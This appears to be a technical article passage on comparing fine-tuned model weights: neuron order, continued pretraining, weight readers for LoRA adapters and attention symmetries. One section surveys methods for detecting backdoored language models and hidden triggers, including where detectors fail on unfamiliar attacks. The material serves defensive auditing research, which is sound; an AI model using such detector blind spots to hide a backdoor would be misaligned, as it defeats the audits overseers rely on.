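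The main experiment compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. In 69 pairs, both models descend from the same base. The shuffling test gave all 69 a p-value of 0.01, and the pairing test gave them p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

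Llemma, a mathematics model, is descended from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama. After 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on, its neuron order still matched Llama 2's with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Comparing the models' outputs was much less informative, because Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

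The matching order in the Llama family comes from the shared starting weights, since shared training data alone doesn't produce it. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, but with different random starting weights and data order. After 18 billion tokens, the tests still showed no sign of a relationship between the two models.

But a tiny p-value doesn't mean that every neuron kept its position. Each layer of these Llama models has 11,008 neurons, so even a weak pattern is highly significant. If only 7% of the neurons in each of the 32 layers matched their own positions and the rest matched at random, the rank correlation in each layer would be about 0.07, and the combined p-value would already be below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. For ordinary fine-tunes, Wang's cosines imply that at most very few neurons moved. For heavily trained models like Llemma, the share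 of neurons still in place is less certain.

### Continued pretraining

Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by training the Qwen2.5 base models much further on code and mathematics. This process, called continued pretraining, can use as much data as training a model from scratch. The Coder models received about 5.5 trillion more tokens. Wang's abstract describes Qwen2.5-Coder as independently trained, but the paper itself explains that the model started from the Qwen2.5 base.

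The table lists Wang's measurements for four of these models and the relative change each cosine would imply if the matrices had equal length.

| Model compared with its base | Cosine | Reported relative change | Change implied by the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.752 | 0.305 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.637 | 0.831 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.97 |

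Only the figure for Coder-7B is consistent with its cosine. The other three are about half what their cosines imply. The range given in the paper's text, 0.30 to 0.47, excludes the Coder-7B figure. The distances reported for the attention-head control are also half the expected size, and they fit a formula that divides by the sum of the two models' lengths instead of the base's length alone. The three low figures probably come from the same formula. Under the original definition, all four changes would be between about 0.6 and 1.

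These deltas are nearly as large as the base weights. Coder-7B's delta is, in relative terms, more than fifty times as large as that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B instruct model. At this size, the half-distance condition no longer guarantees that neurons keep their positions.

### Straight paths between models

Continued pretraining also breaks a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss barrier between two models is close to zero. The mixtures used to measure the barrier,

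(1 − λ) × base + λ × fine-tune

form a straight line between the two weight settings as λ goes from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 while studying networks trained separately from a shared starting point. In the same year, Neyshabur and colleagues reported that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also have this property.

Ordinary fine-tunes of language models can usually be mixed with their base without a sharp drop in performance. Wang mixed the blocks of four base and instruct pairs and found that the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the instruct version to the base. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested a longer fine-tune by training SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems for up to 20,000 steps. They mixed 15 checkpoints from that run with the starting model, and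 accuracy on school mathematics problems changed smoothly along each path, with no pronounced dip.

By contrast, Baumann and colleagues found that mixtures of the Qwen2.5 base and Qwen2.5-Coder did much worse than either model at the three sizes they compared. At 7 billion parameters, the base solved 63.4% of a set of Python problems and Coder solved 68.8%, but the mixture with λ = 0.4 solved only 18.2%. That mixture averaged 43.8% on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.8% for the base and 65.1% for Coder.

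Wang's path test is harder to interpret for these models. The loss rose by 6.7 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) between Coder-1.5B and its base, and by 7.8 nats between Math-1.5B and its base. It rose all the way to the base end even though the base is a working model, probably because Wang mixed only the transformer blocks, which left the base's blocks between the other model's input and output layers. The same problem may affect Llama-3.2-1B, the one ordinary instruct model that failed the test, where the loss rose by 2.7 nats toward the base end. These rises don't establish a barrier between two working models, but the results from Baumann and colleagues do.

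### Do the neurons keep their places after continued pretraining?

Despite the broken path, the neurons of Qwen2.5-Coder still seem to correspond to those of its base. Llemma likewise kept a clear trace of Llama 2's neuron order after 750 billion tokens. Coder-7B's average cosine of 0.64 is low for a fine-tune but far above chance. For a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with 18,944 neurons and 3,584 inputs, the formula from the previous section gives about 0.07 as the largest cosine expected by chance between one neuron's incoming weights and those of any other. Coder-7B's average is almost nine times that. Math-1.5B's average is 0.53, compared with a chance maximum of about 0.11.

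Wang's averages may overstate how well the neurons match, because they give short vectors as much weight as large matrices. A Qwen2.5 block has seven matrices and five vectors of normalization weights and biases. If all five vectors had a cosine of 1, the matrices would average only 0.38 in Coder-7B and 0.19 in Math-1.5B. Both are above chance, but Math-1.5B's average is close enough to chance that some of its neurons could no longer match the base model's.

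An experiment with random noise also suggests that the order of a network's coordinates is hard to erase. Zhang and Goldstein added the noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. When the noise was as large as the embeddings, their cosine similarity with the originals fell to 0.71, and two models dropped to near-chance scores on a knowledge test. Yet the best-fitting rotation from the original embeddings to the noisy ones was almost exactly the identity.

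In another experiment, Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones from scratch with a different vocabulary, while the rest of the network continued training from its old weights. After 4.8 billion tokens, all 896 coordinates of the new embeddings matched their original positions, because the other layers had kept the old order and the new embeddings had to fit it. These experiments concern the coordinates that all the layers share, not the hidden neurons inside each layer.

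*AWM* (2025) reports that a method for comparing weight matrices perfectly separated related from unrelated models across 150 pairs, including models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. A recognizable trace of the base therefore survives very heavy training, but a method can detect ancestry even if some neurons are no longer in their original positions.

Most neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder therefore probably still correspond to the neurons at the same positions in its base. This is an inference from averages and from other models. Neither Wang nor Baumann and colleagues checked it directly by matching each Coder layer to the same layer of the base and counting how many neurons match the base neuron at the same position.

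### Small deltas, straight paths and neuron order

If that inference is right, continued pretraining separates three properties that usually occur together in ordinary fine-tunes.

| Pair of models | Small delta | Good straight path | Same neuron order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and ordinary instruct version | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Base and Qwen2.5-Coder | No | No | Probably |
| Toy base and its swapped fine-tune | No | No | No |
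| Independently trained ResNets after weight matching | No | Yes | As close as matching could make it |

A delta small enough to meet the half-distance condition guarantees that neurons keep their order, but they can also keep it under a large delta. A low-loss path between two models doesn't require a small delta either, as Ainsworth and colleagues found with the ResNets they matched.

Sharing the same neuron order also doesn't guarantee a good path, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. A neuron's effect depends on its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing ones, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of two products. The resulting errors pass from layer to layer. They are small when the delta is small, but can ruin the model when the delta is almost as large as the base.

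Subtracting the Qwen2.5 base from Coder probably still compares most neurons with their own earlier versions, so the delta can show which neurons changed and how. But adding 40% of that delta to the base gives a model that performs far worse than either the base or Coder, so the delta is unsuitable for the arithmetic that works on ordinary fine-tunes.

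## What alignment gives to models that read weights

When neuron i plays roughly the same role in every fine-tune of a base, a weight reader can learn from some fine-tunes what a change at neuron i means and apply this to others, so it shouldn't need any of the remedies for shuffled neurons. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a shared starting point helps. It groups models into model trees, each made up of a base model and everything fine-tuned from it, directly or through other fine-tunes.

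### Learning within one model tree

Horwitz and colleagues trained ResNet9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They picked 50 of the classes at random, then trained one network for a single pass over the data from 25 of the remaining classes. Next, they trained two populations of 500 networks, each network to distinguish 25 classes drawn at random from the 50. The first population all started from the briefly trained network, while each network in the second started from its own random weights.

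A linear weight reader, which could only multiply each weight by a learned coefficient and add the results, was then used to predict which 25 of the 50 classes each network had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for the networks with a shared start and 50.2% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training on more networks from the same tree improved the reader, but adding networks from other trees made it worse. The reader scored 0.844 on one tree when trained on 350 networks from that tree. Adding 350 networks from a second tree lowered the score to 0.752, and adding a third tree lowered it to 0.686. Adding a fourth raised it slightly, to 0.724.

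This is useful in practice because many public models belong to a few large trees. In September 2024, Horwitz and colleagues analyzed about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Twenty trees covered half of them, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models covered over 70%. Hugging Face hosted roughly 800,000 models at the time, but the analysis included only those with information about their base, so the shares for all public models could differ.

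A linear reader for one layer of a large model can need more than a billion coefficients. Horwitz and colleagues instead propose ProbeX, which passes 128 learned input vectors through a single weight matrix and combines the results with a small network. They tested it on 4,000 fine-tunes of four larger image models, with each fine-tune trained on 50 of the 100 classes. ProbeX predicted whether a given class was among the 50 with an accuracy of 0.705 to 0.885, depending on the base model, compared with 0.614 to 0.713 for a linear reader. A third reader used only summary statistics of each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights, which don't depend on neuron order. Its accuracy was 0.502 to 0.631.

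ProbeX also worked on LoRA adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Given an adapter trained on pictures of one kind of object, it picked the right name out of 30 in 89.8% of cases, although it had not been trained on any of those 30 kinds. Horwitz and colleagues read the product BA, while Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, read the factors B and A themselves after converting them to a standard form.

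The learned input vectors are written in one base model's coordinates, so a trained ProbeX works only on that model's tree. Each new tree needs a new ProbeX, which takes less than ten minutes to train.

### Neuron order or starting weights?

The difference between 0.844 and 0.502 looks like the price of losing the common neuron order. But a shared start also gives every network the same starting weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Let G be the linear reader's coefficients, W a network's starting weights and Δ what training added. The reader computes

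⟨G, W + Δ⟩ = ⟨G, W⟩ + ⟨G, Δ⟩

Within one tree, ⟨G, W⟩ is the same number for every network, so the reader can cancel it with a constant. When networks have separate starts, W differs between them, and ⟨G, W⟩ becomes noise unrelated to the classes. This offset would remain even if all 500 networks were in the best possible common order. The offset is also easy to detect. Horwitz and colleagues sorted their larger fine-tunes into the right trees without error by finding the nearest tree average.

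The shared starting weights had also been through one pass of training, while the separate starting weights were untrained. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that this pass might be enough to remove the unwanted variation, but starting 500 networks from the same untrained weights might have worked just as well.

One missing control is to randomly permute the neurons of each network in the one-tree population, then retrain the reader. The outcome for a linear reader is fairly predictable. If the rows of a weight matrix arrive in random order, averaging the reader's coefficients over all row orders can't increase its expected loss, as long as the loss is convex, which the usual choices are. The averaged reader gives every row the same coefficients, so it can use only the sum of each column. In the middle layers, where shuffling reorders both rows and columns, it can use only a single total for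 the whole matrix, or nine totals for a convolution with three-by-three filters. Accuracy would fall to near chance unless those totals happened to distinguish the classes.

Such a fall would show that losing the common order is enough to make a linear reader fail. It wouldn't show that the offset is harmless. Shuffling a whole network also moves the starting weights, which adds noise when there are only a few hundred examples. Two further variants would separate these causes.

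| Weights given to the reader | Common neuron order | Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, as trained | Yes | Same in every file | 0.844 |
| Separate starts, as trained | No | Different in every file | 0.502 |
| One tree, each network shuffled | No | Same, but shuffled differently | Not run |
| One tree, start subtracted, each delta shuffled | No | Removed | Not run |
| One tree, start replaced by different random weights in each file | Yes | Different in every file | Not run |

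The files in the last row wouldn't work as networks, but a linear reader never runs them. Another useful test would be to give both original populations to a reader that ignores neuron order, like the one Navon and colleagues built. Any remaining gap between the two populations could not come from neuron order alone.

In the results for mixed trees, the offset probably explains little of the drop from 0.844 to about 0.7. Four trees have only four sets of starting weights, which differ along at most three directions, and a reader with many thousands of coefficients can become insensitive to three directions and lose almost nothing. A more likely cause is that the deltas of different trees are in unrelated coordinates, so coefficients that suit one tree add noise on another. This is some indirect evidence that neuron order matters, though the trees may also contain different neurons that no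 reordering could match.

### Audits that start from a known base

Someone auditing a fine-tuned language model often knows its base model. They may be looking for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Several recent methods use the base model's weights or coordinates to look for backdoors, and they depend on alignment to different degrees.

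Diff Interpretation Tuning depends on alignment most. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tune answer a question about its own fine-tuning. For the main test, they made 4,760 fine-tunes of one base model. Each referred to a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these, adding the same adapter to each and adjusting it until the combined model named the right topic. They then added it to the other 100 and asked what topic the model had been trained on, without giving the code.

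A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. With the adapter, they averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. When Goel and colleagues asked the fine-tunes without it, the averages were 1.21 and 1.12. In a second test, each fine-tune was trained on 100 news stories based on one headline, and a separately trained adapter had to produce that headline. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

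The method works because one adapter fits every fine-tune of the base. If a weight matrix in the fine-tune is W + Δ, adding the adapter gives W + Δ + BA. If someone had shuffled the neurons that the rows of this matrix belong to, the result would be

P(W + Δ) + BA = P(W + Δ + PᵀBA)

This is the original fine-tune with its adapter scrambled into PᵀBA, an adapter nobody trained. Goel and colleagues define the method for fine-tunes of one fixed model. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps that model's neuron order, so the fine-tunes need no further alignment.

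Weight-Watch, the method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), uses the shared neuron order only to subtract the base model's weights. It then applies the singular value decomposition to each delta, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength called its singular value. For every transformer block, Weight-Watch takes the 20 strongest output directions from the delta of the attention layer's output matrix, and 20 more from the delta of the neurons' outgoing weights. It monitors the running model and flags when its internal activity points along one of these directions either more or less than it did in ordinary conversations.

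Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and backdoor type. In eight of them, Weight-Watch flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary responses. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of responses to prompts with the trigger, probably because the trigger words also occurred in the ordinary conversations.

Shuffling hidden neurons reorders the columns of their outgoing matrix W₂, which doesn't change the output directions of the delta. But subtracting the base from a shuffled file also subtracts unrelated neurons from each other, as in the toy network, and after a thorough shuffle these differences would usually dominate the delta's strongest directions.

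Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a version that skips the subtraction and decomposes the fine-tune's full matrices. This leaves the neuron order intact but brings back the offset from the base's weights. On five models that other researchers had backdoored, the normal method caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts with fewer than 2% false alarms. Without the subtraction, it caught everything in two models but only 45%, 43% and 7% of responses in the other three, with about 10% false alarms. So the base's weights can hide a backdoor even when every neuron is in place. A reader trained on many fine-tunes of one base can learn to cancel those weights, but Weight-Watch examines one model at a time, so it has to subtract them.

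The third method requires only the delta. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look at a LoRA adapter's deltas for the four attention matrices in one layer. They compute five numbers for each:

- its largest singular value
- its overall length
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- how evenly the singular values are spread (their entropy)
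- how heavy-tailed the individual entries are (their kurtosis)

A simple classifier, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, combines the 20 numbers into a score. It made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma).

Reordering the rows or columns of a delta changes none of the 20 numbers, so the detector doesn't depend on neuron order. It benefits from alignment indirectly, because an adapter file already contains the delta in the base's coordinates and no subtraction is needed. Even so, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each family. The most informative of the five numbers was different in each family, and adapters resembled others from the same family much more than they resembled adapters from another family with the same poison status.

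### Reading weights without a base

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) try to do without a reference model. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B to read another network's raw weights, one matrix row at a time, and answer questions about that network. The target networks are one-layer transformers with 16 hidden neurons and about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings.

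Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle on about 4,400 such networks. They had damaged or altered many of them, for example by switching off neurons or amplifying attention matrices, but none contained a backdoor. They then tested the oracle on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, and its AUROC was 0.93 for the standard kind of backdoor. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5. At a setting that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, the oracle also flagged 20% of the clean ones. On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to leave faint traces, the AUROC was 0.81.

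Much of what the oracle learned to report doesn't depend on neuron order, including the overall size of the weights, the number of dead neurons and how strongly one singular value dominates. This probably helps it work without a base model, but it also means the oracle can flag an unusually strong pathway through the attention layer without being able to describe what a backdoor does.

The networks are also tiny. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models examined with Weight-Watch, is more than three million times larger. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in whole weight matrices to become computationally impractical beyond a few million parameters. Methods that use a base model already work on models with billions of parameters, partly because the delta or adapter limits the search to what fine-tuning changed.

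### Comparable but not legible

Alignment makes deltas comparable, because the same entry refers to the same connection in every fine-tune. It doesn't tell anyone what that connection is for. In the toy network, the delta showed that neuron 2 had become more sensitive to the second input, which is informative only to someone who knows what the second input represents. In a deep network, the inputs to a layer are the outputs of earlier layers. If h is the list of numbers arriving at a layer, the delta changes the layer's result by

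(W + Δ)h − Wh = Δh

The effect depends on h, which comes from the base model and the text it is processing, and on what later layers do with the result, neither of which is in the delta.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, show how much comparing adapters can differ from reading them. They tried to recover skill documents, each a page or more of instructions for some kind of task, from the adapters that encoded them. All the adapters were for a single base model, Qwen3-8B.

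The deltas for different skills were mostly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Subtracting the average delta removed nearly 90% of their squared length and left a distinctive remainder for each skill. This subtraction makes sense only if all the deltas share coordinates. A trained encoder then used the weights alone to pick the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters.

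Swadha and colleagues also trained a model to write the document from an encoding of the adapter, but its documents contained only 22.7% of the original's key instructions. With the wrong adapter, they contained 22.5%, so the model had mostly learned to write plausible generic instructions. The adapter's weights improved its predictions by only one or two bits per 1,000 tokens of text, and by no more than about nine bits in any of five variants, whereas identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits.

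Running the adapter was much more effective. With the adapter attached to its base and a small trained writer on top, the combined model recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions, compared with under 2% when the wrong adapter was attached. But it failed on adapters that had learned a skill only from examples of its use, without the document as a training target. These adapters clearly contained the skill, since attaching them gave the base model about half the benefit of having the document in its prompt, but the trained writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions in prose.

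Diff Interpretation Tuning also deals with fine-tunes that learned from examples, and its answers were nearly always good. It had thousands of fine-tunes to learn from and only had to name a topic or a headline. Swadha and colleagues had just 45 adapters to train a writer on example-based fine-tunes, and it recovered about 7%. Some of the illegibility is therefore probably due to a shortage of training data. Still, Goel and colleagues' adapters each learned only a narrow skill. The adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 and 1.08 on news headlines for the two base models, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 and 1.16 on topics, which is about as bad as using no adapter. The fine-tunes in both tests shared a base, so misaligned neurons can't explain the poor results.

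Backdoor detectors have a similar problem with unfamiliar attacks. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) retested the approach of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on Llama-2-7B adapters, training it on some attacks and testing it on others. Its average AUROC was 0.48 after training on one attack and 0.47 after training on several, no better than guessing. But the retest put the detector at a disadvantage, because it used a version with five numbers per adapter instead of 20, on a benchmark that supplies only two of the four attention matrices. For at least three of the four attacks, this version scored only 0.41 to 0.64 even when it was trained and tested on the same attack. The result is therefore better evidence that five numbers were too few than that the original detector can't generalize.

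Z-PEFT, which computes similar statistics for every attention head in every layer, did much better. It averaged 0.94 on attacks it wasn't trained on, but scored only 0.64 on one such attack, called Alpaca, and 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that was also missing from its training data. A score that far below 0.5 means it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The detector had learned what poisoning looks like under particular training methods, and AdaLoRA changes the spread of singular values for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

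Weight-Watch does not learn from labeled fine-tunes, and the directions it finds have no labels either. To interpret these directions in three public instruct models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarize the conversations that matched each direction most and least. The summaries suggested that Qwen2.5-7B used emoji often, and a test confirmed this. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The same method found no political directions in OLMo, although 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data was about politics. The researchers suspect that data can be present without changing the model's behavior much. The method would also miss a backdoor if none of the conversations contained its trigger.

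The triggers are the hardest to recover. Goel and colleagues used the same fine-tunes to retrain their adapter to report the trigger, a secret code, instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test cases for each of five base models. They suggest that naming the code is harder because it requires working backward through the mechanism that recognizes it, while naming the topic only requires setting off the hidden behavior. Similarly, someone can read a program that compares a scrambled password with a stored value and see what it does when the password is right, without learning the password.

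## Ambiguities that a shared base leaves in place

A shared base fixes the order of the neurons, but other parts of a weight file can still vary without changing what the model computes. LoRA adapters are the clearest example. The rows and columns of the delta BA use the base's coordinates, but the r coordinates between B and A, where r is the adapter's rank, exist only in that adapter. They usually start from random values, so they need not match between two adapters for the same base.

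### Many factor pairs for one delta

For any invertible r by r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so the pair (BG, G⁻¹A) is as good a description of the delta as (B, A). The table shows two rank-2 adapters related by the G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of B | (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 2) |
| Rows of A | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) |
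| Rows of BA | (3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) |

Reordering the r coordinates is one choice of G, but G can also stretch, rotate or shear them, so every delta has infinitely many factor pairs. Taking G = −I reverses the sign of every number in the file without changing the product. The original and negated files have a cosine of −1, and averaging them entry by entry gives an adapter full of zeros.

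Multiplying B and A together removes the ambiguity completely, but the product can be very large. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, looked for cheaper ways to read adapters. Their main design, GL-net, multiplies B from the left by a learned matrix Φ and A from the right by a learned matrix Ψ, then multiplies the results together. G cancels:

(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ

Φ and Ψ shrink the product to about 32 by 32 numbers, which an ordinary network can take as input. Putterman and colleagues trained nearly 8,000 adapters for an image generator and a small language model. They compared GL-net with networks whose input was the raw factors, the full product or only the product's singular values.

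| What the reader predicts | Raw factors | Full product | Singular values | GL-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten image classes the adapter learned (accuracy) | 49.6% | 88.9% | 65.6% | 90.4% |
| How many classes it learned (accuracy) | 20.9% | 31.6% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| The model's accuracy on science questions (R²) | 0.107 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Which text sources it learned from (accuracy) | 51.6% | 62.5% | 55.1% | 60.5% |

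The raw-factor reader failed on all four tasks. The full-product reader did well on two of them, even though it treats every row and column position as meaningful, which would work poorly if each adapter had its own neuron order. Putterman and colleagues point out that LoRA adapters generally lack that outer ambiguity. Removing the inner ambiguity still didn't make every question answerable, since no reader identified the text sources well.

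### A standard form for adapters

Han and colleagues took the other route in W2T, published in March 2026. W2T converts each adapter to a canonical form, one fixed representative for all equivalent factor pairs, before any reader is involved. It does this without computing the full product:

1. Factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A (the QR decomposition). The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each R is only r by r.
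2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, so that BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Apply the singular value decomposition (SVD) to M.
4. Multiply M's output directions by Q_B and its input directions by Q_A. The results, with M's singular values, are the SVD of BA.

In the example, M has rows (5, 0) and (0, 2) for the first file and rows (3.54, 3.54) and (−1.41, 1.41) for the second. Both matrices have singular values 5 and 2. After step 4, both files give the output directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), paired with the input directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

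The number of operations grows with (d_out + d_in)r² + r³, where d_out and d_in are the dimensions of the weight matrix, while decomposing the full product takes about d_out·d_in·r. In a timing test, the median time was 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full product.

The SVD leaves two ambiguities of its own. Reversing an output direction and its paired input direction together leaves the matrix unchanged, so W2T needs a fixed rule for signs. And if two singular values are equal, rotating their input and output directions together gives an equally valid SVD. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained adapter, but near-ties make the directions unstable. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) and the matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) both have singular values 1.01 and 0.99. Their difference has a Frobenius norm of 0.02, but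 their singular directions are 45° apart.

W2T's reader is a Transformer that takes each singular value and its two directions as one token. Han and colleagues tested it on 10,177 image adapters, each trained on pictures of one celebrity, by having it predict 40 attributes such as gray hair. W2T's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights rare and common attributes equally, was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for GL-net and 15.6 for the best of three raw-factor readers. When Han and colleagues fed raw factors to the same Transformer, its scores fell close to those of the raw-factor readers, so most of the benefit comes from the canonical form. W2T also predicted language adapters' accuracy on science questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GL-net and 0.77 for the best raw-factor reader.

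All the readers did poorly on two other collections. W2T reached a macro-F1 of 18.3 for 312 attributes of birds and 5.7 for 28 emotions in short texts. GL-net scored 1.2 on emotions, below the 2.9 of a plain raw-factor reader. Each of these adapters was trained on a single photograph or text, while each celebrity adapter was trained on 21 pictures, so the weights may contain little information about these labels. The canonical form also did not win every comparison. When Han and colleagues used the readers to search for adapters trained on the same task, W2T was best on average, but the cosine between raw files worked better for school mathematics (33.4 against 25.0 on a 100-point ranking score).

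### Changes that cancel inside attention

Attention heads have the same kind of ambiguity, and it affects full fine-tunes as well as adapters. A head decides how much one position in the text should draw on another by comparing a query with a key. If x and y are the vectors at the two positions, written as rows, the comparison is x Q Kᵀ yᵀ, where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Only the product QKᵀ matters. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, describe the resulting freedom: for any invertible S, the head computes the same thing after

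Q → QS,  K → K(S⁻¹)ᵀ

The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, have a similar freedom. If several query heads share one key matrix, they must also share S.

A small change of this kind has S = I + E, where the entries of E are small. To first order, it adds QE to the query matrix and −KEᵀ to the key matrix. The product then becomes

(Q + QE)(K − KEᵀ)ᵀ = QKᵀ − QE²Kᵀ

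The terms with a single E cancel. If E is 0.01 times the identity, the query weights grow by 1% and the key weights shrink by 1%, but their product changes by only 0.01%. A delta with this pattern lies along the orbit and has almost no effect on the function.

Such a pattern needs both matrices to change. If an adapter changes the queries but leaves the keys frozen, nothing compensates for QE, so the empty change can't occur (as long as the columns of K are linearly independent). Many current language models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which rules out any S that doesn't commute with those rotations. For a head with 128 columns, this typically leaves 128 free numbers in S instead of 16,384. The corresponding matrix for values and outputs keeps all 16,384.

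GPT-2 Small doesn't use these rotations. Each of its heads has 64 columns, so E has 4,096 free parameters, while Q and K together have 98,304. A delta in a random direction would therefore have about 4% of its squared length in empty directions. A single step of plain gradient descent has no component in those directions, because the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit.

Over many steps, however, some drift is possible even under ideal conditions. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that gradient flow conserves the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK, and that a head's query and key matrices have no other independent conserved quantities. Because this matrix is symmetric, a GPT-2 Small head has only 2,080 conserved quantities for its 4,096 empty directions. The difference of 2,016 corresponds to rotations, like the rotation of the two vectors in the earlier example.

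Adam adds more drift here, as it does for rescaling. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, found no conserved quantities in an attention layer except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. For rescaling, *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) estimates that the variance of the drift grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, assuming that the drifts at different steps are only weakly correlated. A run 100 times as long would then typically drift at least ten times as far.

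Adam also makes the useful part of the delta depend on how the base is stored. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) trained pairs of networks that started out computing the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices. Under Adam, the two networks diverged at the first step, and their QKᵀ products differed by 56% by the end of training. Under SGD, they differed only by numerical noise. Fine-tunes that start from the same file share a rotation, so they avoid this source of variation. In the same paper, copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2 Small weights could be merged without loss of performance.

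This suggests that drift does little harm to arithmetic on ordinary fine-tunes. It matters more to someone interpreting single entries of Q or K, since some may have changed without affecting what the network computes. Comparing QKᵀ before and after fine-tuning avoids the problem, as does putting whole networks in canonical form.

### Near-duplicate neurons

Two neurons with the same incoming weights allow another kind of empty change. Suppose neuron 1 of the toy network, (1.00, −0.50) → 0.60, were split into two neurons that keep its incoming weights and have outgoing weights of 0.40 and 0.20. Raising the first outgoing weight by 0.10 and lowering the second by 0.10 would give a delta with two nonzero entries and no effect on the output. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) calls neurons twins if their incoming weights, including the bias, lie along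 the same line.

If two neurons' incoming weights differ slightly, by a vector ε, opposite changes to their outgoing weights cancel only approximately. For ReLU neurons, moving an amount c of outgoing weight from one to the other changes the output by at most |c|·|ε|·|x|, where x is the layer's input. The smaller ε is, the larger the opposite changes that can nearly cancel. The sum of the changes to the two neurons' outgoing weights shows the real effect better than either change alone.

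Training can also move two near-duplicate neurons so that each ends up closer to the other's starting weights than to its own. Ordinary subtraction still shows how each one moved, because it pairs neurons by their position in the file. Someone who had lost the original order and had to match the neurons by weight could swap the two by mistake. The swap would add a false term to the delta, √2 times as long as the gap between the two base neurons. But this happens only if the neurons moved toward each other by more than that gap in total, so the false term can be at most twice as long as the pair's real delta.

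Exact duplicates are even less of a concern. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and remain duplicates under gradient descent, as *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization* (2019) explains. Their deltas are then the same, so mixing them up changes nothing. Dropout can separate them, according to *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), because it may turn off one while the other keeps learning.

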